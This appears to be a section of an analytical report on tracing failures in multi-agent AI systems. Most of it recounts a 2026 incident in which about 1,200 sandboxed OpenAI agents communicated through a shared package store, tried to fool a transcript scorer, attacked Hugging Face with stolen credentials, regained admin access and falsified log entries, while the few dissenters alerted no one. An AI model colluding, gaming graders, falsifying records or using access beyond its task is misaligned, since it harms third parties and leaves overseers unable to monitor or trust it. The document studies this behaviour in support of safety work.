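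In 95% of cases, the auditor chose a stage that at least one agent had suspected. The table shows the auditor's accuracy when the agents were copies of GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Reports with suspicions | Same reports, suspicions deleted | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent suspected the true origin | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| An agent suspected the true origin | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |

When the agents were all wrong, the auditor was right much less often than the 20% expected from guessing among five stages, even though the original documents usually contained enough information to find the answer. Deleting only the line that named a suspect removed most of the harm, but it also lowered accuracy when a suspicion was right. These figures imply that deleting the line improves overall accuracy if the agents all miss the true origin in more than about 26% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini agents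 missed it in 59.5% of cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, with a similar threshold, missed it in only 27%.

The auditor mostly repeated the agents' accusations, whether they were true or false. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one set of agents and 62.6% with the other. It blamed nobody in 7,996 cases where there was no defect and no agent complained.

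The study's main planned test found no effect of shared responsibility on reporting, and most of the results about the auditor come from exploratory analysis of a simulated supply chain. However, wrong suspicions also did harm when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the auditors, and in a second simulation, which involved delivering software. In that simulation, deleting the suspicions had no clear downside. A developer could therefore have the auditor reach a view from the evidence before it sees anyone's conclusion, much as a developer can save each component's first answer in a debate.

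### Records, auditors or the question?

Missing records are probably the easiest obstacle to remove, but full records do not solve the problem. The auditor in TraceElephant had them and still missed about 70% of the decisive steps. The question is also partly ill-defined, and an operator can resolve much of that ambiguity by setting a rule for what to repair before a failure happens. The advice service's operator might decide to repair the earliest mistake and any check that should have caught it, which would mean changing both the planner and the reviewer.

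Unreliable auditors look like the hardest obstacle to tracing failures. Every defect in Arslan's supply chain had one known origin, but the auditor identified it from the original documents only about 64% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete and precise trace can be given the wrong explanation. A careful record could even make that explanation more convincing.

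A single agent's failures are not clearly easier to trace than a team's. TraceElephant includes 44 failed runs of SWE-Agent, a lone programming agent, and labels its planning and tool use as separate components. With full records, the auditor found the decisive step in 29.6% of these runs, compared with about 31% for the two teams. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", but cues like those Xu and Gao found may explain some of the high accuracy.

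If one model had planned, written and reviewed the deposit program, the service would know at once which model had failed and which supplier to call, but it would still have to find the step at which the one-month limit was lost. A team of models can provide better evidence for finding that step. The reasons a model writes down may not be what led to its action, whether it works alone or with others, but a full record of the team's work would show exactly what plan the coder received and that the limit was missing from it.

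## Do components that are meant to be separate stay separate?

Independent votes and independent checks both require components that stay separate. Developers often try to isolate agents by running each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with no channel to the others. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had isolated this way found one another during a test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

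Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' messages and reasoning for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On the day their report came out, OpenAI published its own technical report, which covers a longer period and the company's response.

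### From separate tests to a team

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and sandbox. As in an ensemble, nothing was supposed to pass between them.

Some agents that got stuck noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget became something like an orchestrator. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the main message board, then sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

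The agents also developed ways to claim tasks, pause shared work and veto one another's plans. Within about a day, the separate components were working as a team, although OpenAI had not changed the design. Anyone who predicts a system's behaviour from its arrangement also has to show that the agents cannot change that arrangement.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

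As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief, and days of discussion did not correct it because they had drawn it from the same paper and had no direct evidence about the scorer.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Testing one agent on solvable tasks with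 an ordinary reasoning budget would probably have missed this behaviour.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but could still reach one another through the shared package store, which did not isolate its users. The advice service could have the same flaw if its five models assessed a lease clause separately but saved documents to one cache. If the first model saved its verdict there, the others might read it before answering. The tally would still show five votes, with no sign that they were no longer independent.

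About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its copies often produced the same ideas. For example, two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours. Agents also understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. Over 90% of 533 agents on the board before the attack quickly joined the attack.

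Earlier runs had shown warning signs. On May 12, an agent left a note in the package store asking others to upload a missing file. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

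The agents' communication was therefore at least partly predictable from earlier runs. The attack on Hugging Face was harder to predict because it depended on what agents happened to find and share. A later review of one training run suggests that OpenAI could have measured how serious the unauthorised communication was. The overall rate stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, so a monitor that counted only how often agents communicated would have missed the change.

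### Objections that stopped nobody

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The third agent complied, but the attack continued.

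An agent that refused to help removed only its own work while hundreds of others carried on, whereas in a vote, enough dissenters can change the result. To stop the attack, a dissenter would have had to alert someone outside the group. An AI search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board, whose readers were the agents taking part.

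If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000 (0.99¹²⁰⁰). More likely, nearly all of them shared a very low tendency to report under these conditions. If so, adding more copies of the same model would have provided little protection. An easy way to contact a person might have helped, but the incident cannot show how much.

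Peer pressure was probably only part of the reason that agents joined. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. An AI analysis labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, sometimes with more than one per agent. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help peers. These labels suggest that most agents joined at least partly because they already had the same goal, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully.

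### Auditing 1,300 transcripts

The investigation took six days on site, over three visits. Wijk and colleagues had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI provided free.

Before the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. These contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found a likely author for 99. They could estimate how many transcripts were missing only because the messages were recorded separately from the transcripts.

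At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. These were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably higher, because an earlier search for deception missed this tampering and the later search that found it also missed some known cases. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That claim is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different records.

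Tamper-evident records would only partly solve this problem, because they cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. An auditor also needs a record that the agent does not control, such as a log kept by the service it contacted.

Three people had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI analysts, which they describe as often unreliable. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analyst described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent's description of the change was deceptive.

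Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysts lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it. The message counts are more reliable because they came mostly from searches for fixed text patterns, whereas the figure of 700 attackers and the account of their motives depend more on AI judgement. Analysts from another developer could have provided a useful check, although they might have made some of the same mistakes.

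Even better analysts would struggle to name one agent as the cause. One agent started the main message board, but others had begun communicating on a different board about five hours earlier. Another agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials, but only after a request on the board had prompted agents to look for them. Removing either agent might only have delayed the attack.

Rerunning the group without one of these agents could have tested which agents mattered most. But the investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. These were reasonable steps to contain the model.

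### How the activity ended

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all or nearly all of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until July 20, so nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deliberately stopped the attack.

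On July 19, agents inside OpenAI using a different internal model found material earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate and stop the ExploitGym runs. The company reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, but it found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. Stopping a large group of agents can therefore require finding every running copy and removing anything later agents could use.

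An earlier repair had failed within days. After the agents' activity crashed the package store on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, erased the messages and blocked the routes that agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Early the next day, agents reached the public internet by another route, and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages again. The repair had left in place the impossible tasks, the shared store and the model's tendency to look for other agents.

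After the July attack, OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes and began adding several independent layers of network restrictions. It also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff investigated an alert but let the run continue.

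OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. But a monitor that detects a known incident may still miss a new one, especially if future agents reveal less of their reasoning.

OpenAI also created a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by up to a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise try to compromise infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would lower the number from 1,000 to ten. Even ten could matter, because a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used.

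### Would different models in opposed roles behave differently?

Defenders of composite systems can reply that this was a poor test of their case. The agents worked under nearly every condition Drexler wants designers to remove to prevent collusion. Most were copies of one model, they had similar goals, they could exchange messages repeatedly, and none had the job of exposing the others. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the research model was not intended for release.

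The incident gives this reply some support. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts in the larger set but only about 5% of the attacking agents. If both figures are accurate, roughly three in ten Sol agents that reached the board joined the attack, compared with six in ten copies of the research model. This is weak evidence that the difference in model caused the gap, because the two models may have had different tasks, budgets or running times. Some Sol agents also still joined, and both models came from the same developer.

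There is somewhat better evidence that components with opposed roles stay separate. OpenAI later gave a reviewing model a set of runs from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. A model assigned to check others may therefore object where a participant would go along. In OpenAI's products, such a reviewer can block an action or ask the user for confirmation. But the reviews of the incident took place after the attack, when the agents could no longer respond to the reviewer. A live reviewer might be easier to mislead, as the judge was misled in the DeepMind training experiments.

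The agents' behaviour also raises doubts about relying on individual incentives to prevent cooperation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results could help others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run, but agreed after other agents urged it to. Many of these volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Incentives still mattered, since another agent abandoned a risky experiment to protect its own result.

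Uncertainty about who had sent a message was also only a partial obstacle. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began using digital signatures to prove their identity. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages between them, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. A designer who gives agents no way to identify one another therefore cannot assume that they won't develop one.

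One incident cannot show how often separated agents will collude. The independent investigators examined a period that OpenAI set, and the agreed scope excluded how well its safeguards worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Controlled experiments have produced related behaviour on a smaller scale. For example, Shen and colleagues' teams shunned objectors, and Hammond and colleagues found a 4% rate of scorer manipulation in their test. Neither experiment measured how often agents in opposed roles would cooperate against the people relying on them.

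A direct test would give agents the same impossible tasks and an accidental way to communicate, then vary whether the agents were copies or different models and whether some had the job of reporting misconduct. The agents with that job would also need a working way to reach a person. Otherwise, researchers could not distinguish an agent that chose to collude from one that objected but had nobody to tell.
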